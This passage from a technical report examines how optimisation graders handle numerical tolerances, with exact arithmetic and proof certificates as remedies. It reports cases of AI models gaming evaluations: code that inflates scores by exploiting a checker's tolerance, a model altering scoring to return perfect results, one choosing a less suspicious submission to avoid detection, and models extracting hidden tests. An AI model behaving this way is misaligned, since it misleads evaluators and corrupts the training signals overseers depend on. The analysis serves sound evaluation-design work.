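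## When use of a tolerance counts as gaming the grader

A workshop plan may need slightly more than 14 planks because of rounding, a solver's tolerance, selection among many programs, or a line of code that targets the checker's limit. The plan earns the same score in every case, but the cause affects what to do next. A rounding error needs no action, while code that targets the limit is a reason to examine the program's other scores.

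### Four ways to use the tolerance

The workshop's checker again allows an excess of 0.01 planks, so the best feasible plan earns £342 and the best accepted plan £342.21.

Rounding error is the most innocent source of excess. Near 14, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so a correct plan can come out at 14.000000000000002 planks. The excess is unintended and worth about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ pounds.

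A solver can leave a larger excess: with a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it may return a plan that needs 14.0000004 planks, which adds less than a thousandth of a penny. Gurobi says that its solver does not explicitly search for such answers, and the program's author has only called it. In the big-M example, an equally ordinary call saved almost £1,000, so a large gain doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

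Selection can push answers to the tolerance limit even if the tolerance appears in none of the programs. Suppose a search produces plans whose excess is spread evenly between 0 and 0.02 planks, because the programs stop their calculations at slightly different points. The checker rejects any excess above 0.01, and the search keeps the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest accepted excess. With n accepted plans, that excess averages 0.01 × n/(n + 1) planks, which is 0.005 for one plan, 0.0091 for ten and 0.00999 for a thousand.

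Some researchers design their scoring to prevent solutions from exploiting the tolerance. In one AlphaEvolve problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Eight corners in two tight clusters of four almost satisfy this condition. If the corners in each cluster lie within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of each other, their distances from any corner in the other cluster differ by at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, and a checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would count them as equal. They therefore divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which penalises corners that are close together. The search found no genuine example.

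Finally, code can aim at the limit. A program that sets the stock to 14.01 planks, or reads the checker's tolerance and adds it to the stock, gets £342.21 on its first attempt. "Aim" describes what the code does, not what the language model that wrote it intended.

Ha and colleagues' packing run included a note for later programs to keep circle centres apart by at least the sum of the radii minus the tolerance. This is a borderline case, because a program can use the checker's limit only to avoid discarding packings that would pass. A program games the grader when it enlarges the circles until they reach that limit.

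### Hard cases

Existing definitions of cheating leave many of these cases open. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, says a model cheats when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task disallows. A tolerance is not a bug, and a task might not specify whether code can use it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt when an agent's commands show it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. This definition does not clearly cover a program that finds 3 tables and 2 metres of shelving and then adds a centimetre, because the program has done nearly all the intended work.

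Using the full tolerance can be legitimate if a published rule allows it. Entrants in the CEC 2006 competition broke no rule by using the whole margin allowed on equality constraints, but presenting the resulting 0.7499 as the true minimum of g11 would still be misleading. Wang and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling the packing task that allows a tolerance CirclePacking-T and the strict one CirclePacking.

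Repairing the answer before scoring also removes the objection. A program can search with 14.01 planks, then cut the shelving back to 2 metres and submit the £342 plan. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses a similar method for a mathematical bound. Its search uses floating-point arithmetic, and a separate step then rounds the solution to fractions and certifies the bound exactly. A program that repairs its answer only after scoring keeps the higher score that the unrepaired answer earned.

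Whether a model discloses its use of a tolerance determines whether it was honest, but not which score it should get. Suppose a model submits the £342.21 plan with a comment saying that the plan uses 0.01 planks more than are in stock. A person who reads the comment can correct the score, but an automatic grader that ignores comments still sends £342.21 to the leaderboard or the training run.

Measurement error is a good reason to accept a small excess. Gurobi notes that numerical error in a sensibly scaled constraint is usually far smaller than the error in the input data. If the workshop knows its stock only to within 0.0025 planks, nobody can show that a plan needing 14.002 planks is infeasible. But if the true stock is equally likely to be anywhere from 13.9975 to 14.0025 planks, a plan needing exactly 14 works half the time and one needing 14.002 works one time in ten. Uncertainty about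 the stock is therefore no reason to add the excess deliberately, and a cautious planner would use slightly less than 14.

### "The checker accepts it, so it is a valid answer"

This defence of a high score rests on three premises:

1. The task is whatever the checker tests.
2. The checker's author chose the tolerance and so permitted every violation within it.
3. The tolerance is the same for everyone, so using it is fair.

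The first premise is wrong when the checker is only an approximate test of the task. The workshop has 14 planks, so it cannot carry out a 15-plank plan, even if a checker that counts in hundreds accepts it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes the same gap in reasoning tasks, where models pass the verifier without doing the intended reasoning, even though they don't tamper with the tests. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists "floating-point edge cases" among the inputs that may produce artificially high scores. Calling a score artificially high assumes a standard other than the evaluator's output. The premise does hold for a task like CirclePacking-T, whose definition includes the tolerance.

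The second premise holds only if the author meant to permit deliberate use of the tolerance. An author who copies 10⁻⁶ from a solver's defaults probably means to forgive rounding. The reference optimum can help show what the author intended. The CEC organisers listed values that an answer can reach only by using the margin, whereas a reference of £342 in a workshop grader is no evidence that its author expected £342.21.

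The third premise holds only if every entrant knows the tolerance and is willing to use it. For example, an exact method would have failed the CEC competition's test on g03. Even if all entrants are treated equally, the workshop's owner is still a hundredth of a plank short.

The argument does give some reason not to punish the program. If the rules allow an excess of 0.01, a penalty for using it enforces a rule that nobody stated. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model-based judges to assess both whether successful solutions exploited gaps in the tests and whether hidden tests required unsupported assumptions. When a tolerance is too loose, it is fairer to correct the checker and rescore every answer than to accuse one program of cheating.

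### "The gain is too small to matter"

This argument also has three premises: the tolerance changes the score only slightly, no decision depends on so small a change, and training will not respond to it.

The first premise, that the gain is small, holds only for some problems. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ adds at most 0.0000156 to the score for 26 circles, but it removed almost £1,000 of cost in the nine-plant example. Someone therefore has to calculate the possible gain for each problem.

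The second premise fails when a ranking depends on late decimal places, as it does for ShinkaEvolve's and ThetaEvolve's packings. Programs can act on even smaller differences while they run. One in *Escher-Loop* (2026) accepts a change to its packing if the sum of the radii rises by more than 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to the smallest difference that ordinary floating-point numbers can express at that size. The premise is safer for a benchmark that only checks whether an answer is within 1% of the optimum, because a tiny gain then matters only for answers close to that threshold.

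Whether training responds to a tiny gain from the tolerance depends on how it turns scores into rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four attempts find the best strict packing and the fourth gains another 0.0000156 from the tolerance. The fourth then gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as if the gain had been a whole unit.

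Two details can weaken this effect. If the implementation adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, the +1.73 falls to 0.11. If one attempt in the group fails outright and scores −0.1, the failure makes the standard deviation much larger, so the gain from the tolerance almost disappears.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last replacement. Responses that exploited this earned the same reward as correct ones. A tolerance creates a worse incentive when the grader scores the objective value, because an infeasible answer that exploits the tolerance earns more than the correct one.

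*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on training with imperfect verifiers, includes a case in which the measured reward and the true reward diverged from about step 250, although the checker was a deterministic logic program. In another experiment, six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of them began exploiting the verifier within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four exploited it little or not at all. These results show that training can amplify a checker's weakness, but neither tests a gain as small as a change in a late decimal place.

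### Signs of deliberate use

One test is to change the tolerance and run the same program again. The table shows what would happen to four workshop programs.

| How the program gets its plan | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a solver at default settings | £342.00 | £342.00 | £342.00 |
| Returns a fixed plan that an earlier search selected | rejected | £342.21 | £342.21 |
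| Sets the stock to 14.01 planks | rejected | £342.21 | £342.21 |
| Reads the checker's tolerance and adds it to the stock | £342.02 | £342.21 | £344.10 |

A score that rises and falls with the tolerance, as in the last row, is strong evidence that the program was written to exploit it. Rejection at the tighter setting shows only that the answer depended on the looser tolerance. A solver with loose defaults, such as OSQP, could also fail the tighter test without any attempt to exploit the checker. The second and third programs give identical results, although only the third contains a false stock level, so a reviewer has to read the code to tell them apart.

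Violations that cluster at the limit are ambiguous evidence of gaming, because selection alone produces clustering among the winners. Programs written before any selection give better evidence. Suppose 100 such programs pass. If their violations were spread evenly from 0 to 0.01 planks, about one would fall between 0.0099 and 0.01. Forty in that range would need another explanation, though it could be an innocent one, such as a solver whose own tolerance equals the checker's.

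It is also normal for results to cluster at a limit when the limit is the target. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster programs to train a model. Its best evolved program reached a validation loss (a measure of the model's error) of 3.280 in 172.68 seconds, compared with 176.7 seconds for an earlier record with the same loss. If the contest requires a loss of about 3.28, as these figures suggest, it makes sense to stop there.

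A constant in the code that equals the checker's tolerance is useful evidence of gaming only if its role is clear. The *Escher-Loop* program uses 10⁻⁷, which is ShinkaEvolve's tolerance, as one of several step sizes for moving circles. The 10⁻⁵ in Jeong and colleagues' packing program keeps the centres away from the sides of the square. A constant that loosens a constraint is more suspicious, especially if the checker's tolerance is an unusual number such as 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. By contrast, the instructions that *HarnessTTT* (2026) evolved for packing 26 circles tell the model to check every candidate for feasibility and repair any listed violations before scoring.

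A model trying to avoid detection could stop short of the limit, which would remove the clustering. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case of this general kind, in which the model chose a less suspicious submission over a near-perfect but obviously dishonest one. Its reasoning explicitly mentioned avoiding detection.

### What evaluators report about models exploiting scoring code

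The published observation closest to a tolerance case is in *math discovery at scale*, a copy of a post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the AlphaEvolve study with Georgiev. Tao writes that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the verification code, including "overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions". Most other reports concern hidden tests, stored answers or unreliable judges. In *Gaia2* (2026), for instance, an agent in training learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output, which led a language-model judge to pass wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this.

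System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, describe similar behaviour. The digest of the Mythos Preview card lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect scores. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in that model's card.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a result, although the cheating did not involve numerical tolerances. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time.

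| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup, but cautions that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

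Reported rates vary widely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that nearly every coding model it tested tried to look up an answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and the study did not test GPT models. Cole and colleagues found attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Of the 14 models, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%.

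Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. *Coding or Cheating?* reports how many models ever made an attempt, whereas Cole and colleagues report the share of trials. The threshold also matters within a single study. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a language-model judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The threshold is 0.3 for an attempt, which includes merely looking for solution files, and 0.85 for an exploit. An exploit is successful only if the run also earns the reward.

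The design of the grader affects how much an attempt to game it can gain. Cole and colleagues ran their grader separately from the agent's workspace, with its own clean copy of the checking code, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some reward. Setting those scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points out of 100 and did not change the rankings.

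## Exact arithmetic and checkable certificates

A checker with a tolerance of zero leaves no slack to exploit, but in ordinary computer arithmetic it also rejects some correct answers, such as loading the van with 0.1 and 0.2 tonnes when its limit is 0.3. *Rational arithmetic* avoids these false rejections by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers, each as long as necessary, so that addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are exact.

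### Checking one row in fractions

The checker converts the data and the submitted values to fractions, evaluates each row and compares the result with the limit. For the van:

```
1/10 + 2/10  =  3/10  ≤  3/10      passes
```

The conversion has to start from the decimal text. If the checker first reads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as floating-point numbers and then converts those to fractions, the fractions include the rounding errors, and the load exceeds the limit by exactly 1/2⁵⁵ of a tonne. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, therefore read 0.333 as 333/1000. The whole-number test is equally strict, so 1.000001 fails because it equals 1000001/1000000.

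Many good answers from ordinary solvers also fail an exact check. A plan for 3 tables and 2.0000004 metres of shelving is right except for an error of the size solvers normally leave, but it needs 1/2,500,000 of a plank more than is available. Equations are even harder to satisfy exactly. If three equal shares must add up to 1 tonne, the constraint is 3x = 1, which no finite decimal satisfies. Either the program has to submit the fraction 1/3 or the grader has to repair the answer before checking it.

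*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes such a repair. Version 10 of SCIP has an exact mode that solves MIPs without tolerances. Its quick search methods still use floating-point arithmetic and are rather unlikely to produce an exactly feasible answer. SCIP therefore applies the round, fix and re-solve test from the section on big-M constraints to promising answers, but does the second solve exactly. For the plan above, this gives exactly 2 metres of shelving.

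### Solving a linear program exactly

Working in fractions from start to finish is slow, partly because the numerators and denominators grow. Adding 1/3, 1/7 and 1/11 already gives 131/231. Exact solvers therefore do most of their computation in floating-point arithmetic and then correct the result.

One way to do this is *iterative refinement*. Suppose a solver keeps only three digits and has to solve 3x = 1.

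1. It returns x = 0.333. In exact arithmetic, the remaining error is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001.
2. Magnify the error 1,000 times and solve for the correction: 3d = 1, so d = 0.333.
3. Shrink the correction again and add it: x = 0.333 + 0.000333 = 0.333333.

Each round adds three correct digits, although the solver never works with more than three. After a few rounds the program looks for a simple fraction close to the result, finds 1/3, and substitutes it into the equation. This check is exact, so it would reject a wrong fraction. In a full linear program, the same procedure also refines the dual values.

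*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) compares refinement, which the solver SoPlex uses, with precision boosting, which reruns the calculation with more and more digits. Refinement is usually faster but may struggle when the equations are nearly redundant. For precision boosting, the paper proves that with enough digits and suitable internal tolerances, a floating-point simplex solver makes the same choices at every step as an exact one. The solver needs these tolerances to decide whether a tiny computed number is really zero.

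### Proving that nothing better exists

Even an exact check of a plan can't rule out a better one. The grader needs a dual bound to do that, and an ordinary solver calculates its bound from rounded dual values.

In the workshop's relaxation, the plank constraint has a dual value of £25. Suppose the solver returns 24.9999. The objective can then be split up as follows:

```
100t + 70b + 21s  =  24.9999 (4t + 3b + s)  +  0.0004t  −  4.9997b  −  3.9999s
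```

The bracket is at most 14, so the first term is at most 349.9986. The two negative terms can't raise the total, since b and s are at least zero. If the model limits t to 4, the remaining term, 0.0004t, adds at most 0.0016, and £350.0002 is a *safe dual bound*. A program that ignored this last term would report a bound of £349.9986, which is too low because 3.5 tables earn £350 in the relaxation.

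Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published this correction in 2004. It turns any dual values into a valid bound, though poor values give a loose one. It doesn't need fractions, because in a maximisation the program can round every step upwards, so that rounding errors only loosen the bound. It does need a finite limit on each variable with a leftover term, because without the limit on t, the term 0.0004t could be arbitrarily large.

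*NeuralCert* (2026) uses a different repair for bounds on the size of mathematical codes. It rounds the dual values to fractions, adjusts them until they satisfy every dual constraint exactly, and increases the bound to account for the adjustment. An early version of the software had a matrix shifted by one column and returned 32.0000887 instead of 32. A test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would have accepted that result.

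A safe bound and an exactly feasible answer together limit how far the answer can be from the optimum. Casablanca and colleagues let the user choose this limit, δ, and stop the solver once the exact values of the bound and the answer differ by at most δ. For the workshop's relaxation, the plan worth £350 and the bound of £350.0002 would satisfy any δ of at least 0.0002. The constraints have no tolerance in this method, so increasing δ can yield a worse plan but never an infeasible one.

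### Exact branch and bound

SCIP's exact mode applies these ideas throughout the search. It solves each relaxation in floating-point arithmetic and derives a safe bound. It calls the exact linear solver if the faster methods fail, and at certain other points, such as when the relaxation's answer nearly satisfies the whole-number requirement.

Exact SCIP prevents the big-M leak because it still branches on the first fractional variable when all the fractional parts are smaller than the usual tolerance. In the plant example, that variable is y, at 0.000009. With y = 0 the plant can't meet demand, so y must be 1 and the cost is £1,018 instead of £18.009.

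SCIP's exact mode is slower. Hojny and colleagues compared it with SCIP's default settings and with a reduced version that leaves out the features the exact mode doesn't support. They used the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, with a two-hour time limit and three random seeds per instance.

| Setting | Solved to optimality | Exact mode's slowdown, solved by at least one setting | Exact mode's slowdown, solved by all three |
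|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | – | – |
| Reduced floating-point | 235 | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Default floating-point | 342 | 10.8 times | 6.8 times |

The paper calls the solved cases "instances", but the benchmark has only 240, so the counts must refer to runs with different seeds. Much of the slowdown comes from missing features, which later versions may add. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) cites an earlier slowdown of 8.1 times, but the two figures don't show a trend because the floating-point solver used for comparison also changed.

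### A certificate for the workshop

Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against programming errors in the solver. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, address this with a file format, VIPR, in which a solver records its proof as a list of statements. A much simpler program can then check the statements in order, using only a few rules.

A VIPR certificate contains the problem, the best answer, the claimed bounds and the derivation. The derivation can add up constraints with suitable multipliers, round a limit when everything on the other side is a whole number, and combine cases that cover every possibility. Branch and bound on the workshop ended in four cases, and a certificate for its optimum could prove them like this:

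| Case | Constraints combined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| t ≥ 4 | plank limit, less 4 × (t ≥ 4) | 3b + s ≤ −2, so no plan exists |
| t ≤ 3, b ≤ 0 | 21 × plank limit + 16 × (t ≤ 3) + 7 × (b ≤ 0) | profit ≤ 342 |
| t ≤ 2, b ≥ 1 | 70/3 × plank limit + 20/3 × (t ≤ 2) + 7/3 × (−s ≤ 0) | profit ≤ 340 |
| t ≥ 3, b ≥ 1 | plank limit, less 4 × (t ≥ 3) and 3 × (b ≥ 1) | s ≤ −1, so no plan exists |

To check the second row, the program multiplies out the left-hand sides, which gives 84t + 63b + 21s + 16t + 7b, exactly the objective. Doing the same with the limits gives 294 + 48 + 0 = 342. The four cases cover all whole numbers of tables and benches, so no feasible plan earns more than £342. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

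The checker could itself contain bugs. SCIP comes with a checker written in C++. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) argues that this checker sometimes relies on assumptions about solver behaviour rather than strictly on the format's rules, and presents an independent alternative. Another checker, built with the proof system HOL4 and the verified compiler CakeML, has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

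Two gaps remain even with a perfect checker. First, SCIP can't yet certify presolve in this format, so its proof of optimality covers only the simplified problem. It writes a separate certificate that the final answer is feasible in the original problem, but this doesn't show that presolve kept the best answer. Second, *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a software mistake may cause the certificate to contain a different problem from the intended one. A grader should compare the problem statement in the file with its own model.

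Certificates can also become too large to use. Exact SCIP took about 5.2 days to settle the eight-element case of Chvátal's conjecture, which concerns families of sets. The run wrote no certificate; one would have exceeded a terabyte, too large for the VIPR checker. Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, split the problem into smaller cases and verified a certificate for each.

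### Exact checks of model-written work

Grading model-written code often also involves checking whether the program's optimisation model means the same as the reference model. Zhu and Xu (2026) do this using fractions in *ModelEquivBench*. After matching the variables, their system tries to derive all of each model's constraints from the other's. If it succeeds in both directions, the models allow the same answers. To prove that they differ, it looks for an answer that only one of them allows.

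The choice of units does not affect such a proof. If a program counts the workshop's planks in hundreds, multiplying its constraint by 100 gives the reference constraint, so the two are equivalent. If a program assumes a stock of 15 planks, making 3 tables and a bench satisfies its constraint but violates the reference constraint, which proves that the models differ.

Gurobi builds and exports the models, reads model files and runs the simpler tests used for comparison, but it has no role in these proofs. A separate verifier checks each proof without relying on a solver status or a floating-point tolerance.

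Zhu and Xu tested three language models on 173 problems, each worded in two ways, for 346 tasks per model.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that produced a usable model | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Of these, with variables matched to the reference | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Of these, with a verdict on whether the same answers are feasible | 114 | 45 | 87 |
| Programs that ran but had a proven mismatch of some kind | 49 | 35 | 25 |

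Even with the variables matched, the system reached a verdict on the feasible answers for only 35–53% of the programs. Some programs hit the 120-second limit, and others were beyond the system's methods. An undecided program may still be correct, so a grader needs a policy for these cases. The study also didn't show that exactness is always necessary, because strict matching of objective values produced no false acceptances in any of the three runs.

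*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches more verdicts on a larger collection of mostly small problems. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, to search for a decision that the written model allows and the code forbids, or the reverse. With a ten-second limit, the solver decided 94.6% of 3,034 problems. It decided every model with up to four constraints but only 4 of the 14 with 1,000 or more.

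One case shows the SMT solver's advantage over a language-model reviewer. The task was to assign five construction companies to five stores at the lowest cost. The program's answer had costs of 7, 9, 6, 6 and 6, and its total of 34 matched the reference. A reviewing system called Opt-Verifier rejected it and proposed an alternative with costs of 4, 9, 12, 6 and 6, which it added up to 34 instead of 37. The SMT solver found no assignment that costs less than 34, so the original answer was optimal. Opt-Verifier's review took five language-model calls and 44 seconds.

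Opt-Verifier flagged problems in 58% of the model-code pairs that the exact check had found equivalent. But Zhang and colleagues note that their verdicts depend on the translation into formulas and on the SMT solver, which doesn't produce a proof that another program could check.

Bai and colleagues do require such a proof. Their checker is for MIPs that an AI agent has rewritten to make them easier to solve. The certificate must show how to turn any feasible answer to either version into a feasible answer to the other that is no worse. This proves that the two optima are equal without solving either problem. The checker accepted certificates for rewritten versions of all 240 MIPLIB instances, with a median time of 0.312 seconds. In a separate test it rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. The times exclude reading the model from text and producing the certificate, so they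 show only that the check itself is fast.

### Logarithms, roots and interval arithmetic

The CEC problem g11, from the section on impossible scores, has its optimum at x₁ = 1/√2. This is irrational, so an exact checker that takes fractions can't be given the optimum itself, only a point close to it. With x₁ = 7071/10000 and x₂ = 49999041/100000000, the equation x₂ = x₁² holds exactly, and the objective is less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the minimum of 0.75.

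When a formula contains roots or logarithms, the checker can use *interval arithmetic*. It replaces each such number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds every later step outwards, so the true value always lies between the two. For example, √2 lies between 1.41421356 and 1.41421357. If two circles have centres √2 apart and radii that add up to 1.4142135, they certainly don't overlap. If the radii add up to 1.414213565, the checker needs more digits to decide. If the circles touch exactly, more digits may never settle it. (For this particular test the checker can avoid the root by comparing squares in fractions.)

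The matrix-multiplication result from the previous section uses the same principle. The number of steps needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows roughly as n to the power ω, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowers the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Any feasible answer to a certain optimisation problem proves such a bound, so even a tiny constraint violation would invalidate the proof.

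The problem has nearly 7 million variables, and its main constraint requires a sum to be at least 8 log₂ 7. The verification rounds the variables to fractions, then replaces each logarithm with a fraction that makes the requirement slightly stricter. For log₂ 7 (2.80735492…), a slightly larger value such as 2.807355 would work. A solution that meets the stricter requirement must also meet the original one. When the paper appeared, the solution and verification code were still being prepared for release, so outsiders could not yet repeat the check.

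Interval arithmetic can give bounds much wider than the true range. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two x's as independent gets a range from −1 to 1. The usual remedies are to rearrange the formula or split the range of x into smaller pieces, and both take more work.

For nonlinear problems, proving optimality is much harder than checking an answer. SCIP's exact mode covers only linear constraints and objectives. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) found no rational solver for its problems with quadratic constraints, so it used Gurobi. It lists the solver's feasibility tolerances as one of two "glaring holes" in its computational proofs.

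### Rounded data and wrong models

Exact arithmetic uses the data as written, including any errors. If a task gives 1/3 as 0.333 and requires three such shares to add up to 1, the checker gets 999/1000 and rejects every plan. If the workshop has 15 planks but the data give 14.9999, an exact checker will reject the £370 plan, although the workshop could carry it out. Zhu and Xu therefore claim exactness only for the numbers in the model file, not for quantities that someone rounded before writing it.

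An exact check of the wrong model also cannot prove anything about the task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a company decides how many of each of four kinds of tour to offer, minimising cost subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. The language model left both quality requirements out of its equations and its code. The program returned zero tours at zero cost, which is feasible and optimal for both the equations and the code in exact arithmetic. With the requirements restored, the minimum cost is 16,300.

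## How graders should set and report tolerances

Most graders receive rounded decimals, either from an ordinary solver or directly from a language model, so they have to allow some error. The tolerance should be tight enough to reject wrong answers but loose enough to accept correct ones that have been rounded.

### Limits that are too loose or too tight

The test problem alu10_7 has no feasible answer, by construction. According to *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*, SCIP 2.1 and CPLEX 12.3 nevertheless returned answers with objective values of 83, 84 and 91, depending on the solver and its settings. Each answer broke the constraints slightly but stayed within the solvers' relative tolerances. Both versions are old, but a grader that applied the same tolerances today would accept all three answers.

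The opposite error affects very large quantities, such as Gurobi's example of a variable that ranges up to 10¹⁰, because neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size are further apart than the default tolerance. If a grader checks a budget of £10 billion in pounds, a plan that spends exactly the whole budget fails if its computed total is one floating-point step too high. If the grader counts in millions of pounds, the limit is 10,000 and the same tolerance covers about half a million floating-point steps at that size, but it also allows a plan to overspend by £1.

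Answers that language models write out themselves contain much larger errors. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) asked two models to divide a power budget among radio channels by listing one number per channel. The typical tolerance on the total is 10⁻⁶. For 150 channels and a budget of 60, the numbers from OpenAI's o4-mini added up to 60.4482, and those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview added up to 60.0105. Both answers counted as invalid, although both resembled the optimal allocation.

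o4-mini had made a real mistake. The paper prints four of its non-zero allocations next to the optimal ones, and all four are about 0.0045 too high. But the same limit would often reject a model that had made no mistake at all. Both lists give up to four decimals, and rounding 150 optimal values to four decimals typically changes their total by about 0.0003, upwards as often as downwards. The prompt asks for numbers "summing to P", the budget, so about half of all perfectly calculated lists would fail unless the model printed more digits or rounded down.

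A grader can derive a better limit from the output format. Rounding to four decimals changes each value by at most 0.00005, so it can change the total of 150 values by at most 0.0075. A grader that requires four decimals should allow at least that much, or require more digits. Gemini's list would still fail, because its excess of 0.0105 is more than rounding can cause.

For equations, Guo and Bereyhi used looser tolerances, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². They tested these on the problem of finding the feasible point nearest to a given target, and looser tolerances raised the share of valid answers. With a tolerance of 10⁻³ and up to five attempts, Gemini 3 Flash Preview found a valid answer to 93.3% of the problems with 30 variables and 13.3% of those with 60.

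The looser limits also weaken the test of optimality. A point that violates the equation in the direction of the target can be closer to the target than any feasible point. Guo and Bereyhi count an answer as suboptimal only if it is worse than the reference by more than 0.01%, and they set no limit on how much better it may be. A constraint tolerance of 10⁻² could therefore cause a slightly suboptimal answer to be graded as optimal.

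### What existing checkers permit

Koch and colleagues describe the 2010 version of the checker for MIPLIB, the standard collection of test problems for MIP solvers. The checker combines exact arithmetic with loose limits. It reads each problem from its text file and treats 0.3333333 as 3,333,333/10,000,000, even if the modeller meant 1/3. By default, it permits an absolute violation of up to 10⁻⁴ on every constraint and bound, and lets integer variables be the same distance from a whole number. These limits are 100 and 10 times Gurobi's defaults, respectively. Some leniency is reasonable because the checker has to deal with solvers that apply different feasibility rules.

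The checker also recomputes the objective. It accepts the solver's figure if the two differ by less than 10⁻⁴, or by less than 10⁻⁷ relative to the recomputed value. It doesn't test optimality. A separate script compares the result with a list of known values. It reports a mismatch if the solver labels a solvable problem infeasible or returns an "optimal" value significantly worse than the known one, but not if the value is better than the known one.

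In the plant example with M = 100,000, a switch value of y = 0.00009 would pass the whole-number test. The checker would accept a cost of £18.09 instead of £1,018, and the script would report no mismatch. This gap is tolerable in a benchmark for established solvers, which don't search for such answers and may occasionally find a better value than the listed one. A grader that selects programs by score should not leave the same gap.

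Koch and colleagues were stricter with their reference values. They rounded the integer variables of the best answers and solved for the remaining variables in exact arithmetic. For the problem rocII-4-11, some solvers gave a minimum of −6.6556387 and others −6.65275574, a difference of 0.04%, and some of the answers were infeasible after rounding and re-solving. Koch and colleagues don't call this a solver error, because solvers are only meant to satisfy the constraints to within their tolerances.

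Some reference values that MIPLIB now publishes also seem to contain small numerical errors. The list gives 339.9999999983871 for the problem qap10 and 6259.999997125895 for neos-5093327-huahum, where the true minima are probably 340 and 6260. A grader that required an answer at least as good as the reference would fail the exact optimum of both. Allowing an absolute difference of 10⁻⁶ would pass the first but still fail the second.

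The reference value can also be further from the optimum if its author used a solver's default MIP gap. For commercial solvers, that default is between 0.0001% and 0.01%, according to *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024). On a problem worth £1 million, a gap of 0.01% allows an error of about £100. The MIPLIB scripts set the gap to zero.

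ConstraintBench gives an answer that breaks one constraint the same result as an answer that breaks them all. Tso and colleagues state a tolerance of 0.1% for the objective but no numerical tolerance for the constraints. A looser constraint tolerance would probably have changed few results, because only 105 of the 4,314 violations they recorded (2.4%) were in the category they describe as near misses, such as a slightly exceeded budget. Most of the rest came from misread problems, for example schedules that gave tasks too little time.

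The limit on the objective had a much larger effect. Averaged over the six models, 17.1% of tasks had an "optimal" answer at a threshold of 0.1%, 24.4% at 1% and 38.1% at 5%.

| Checker | Constraints | Whole numbers | Objective | If the value beats the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 10⁻⁴, absolute | 10⁻⁴ | must agree with the recomputed value | passes |
| Tso and colleagues | all must hold, no figure stated | required | within 0.1% of the optimum | optimal if within 0.1% |
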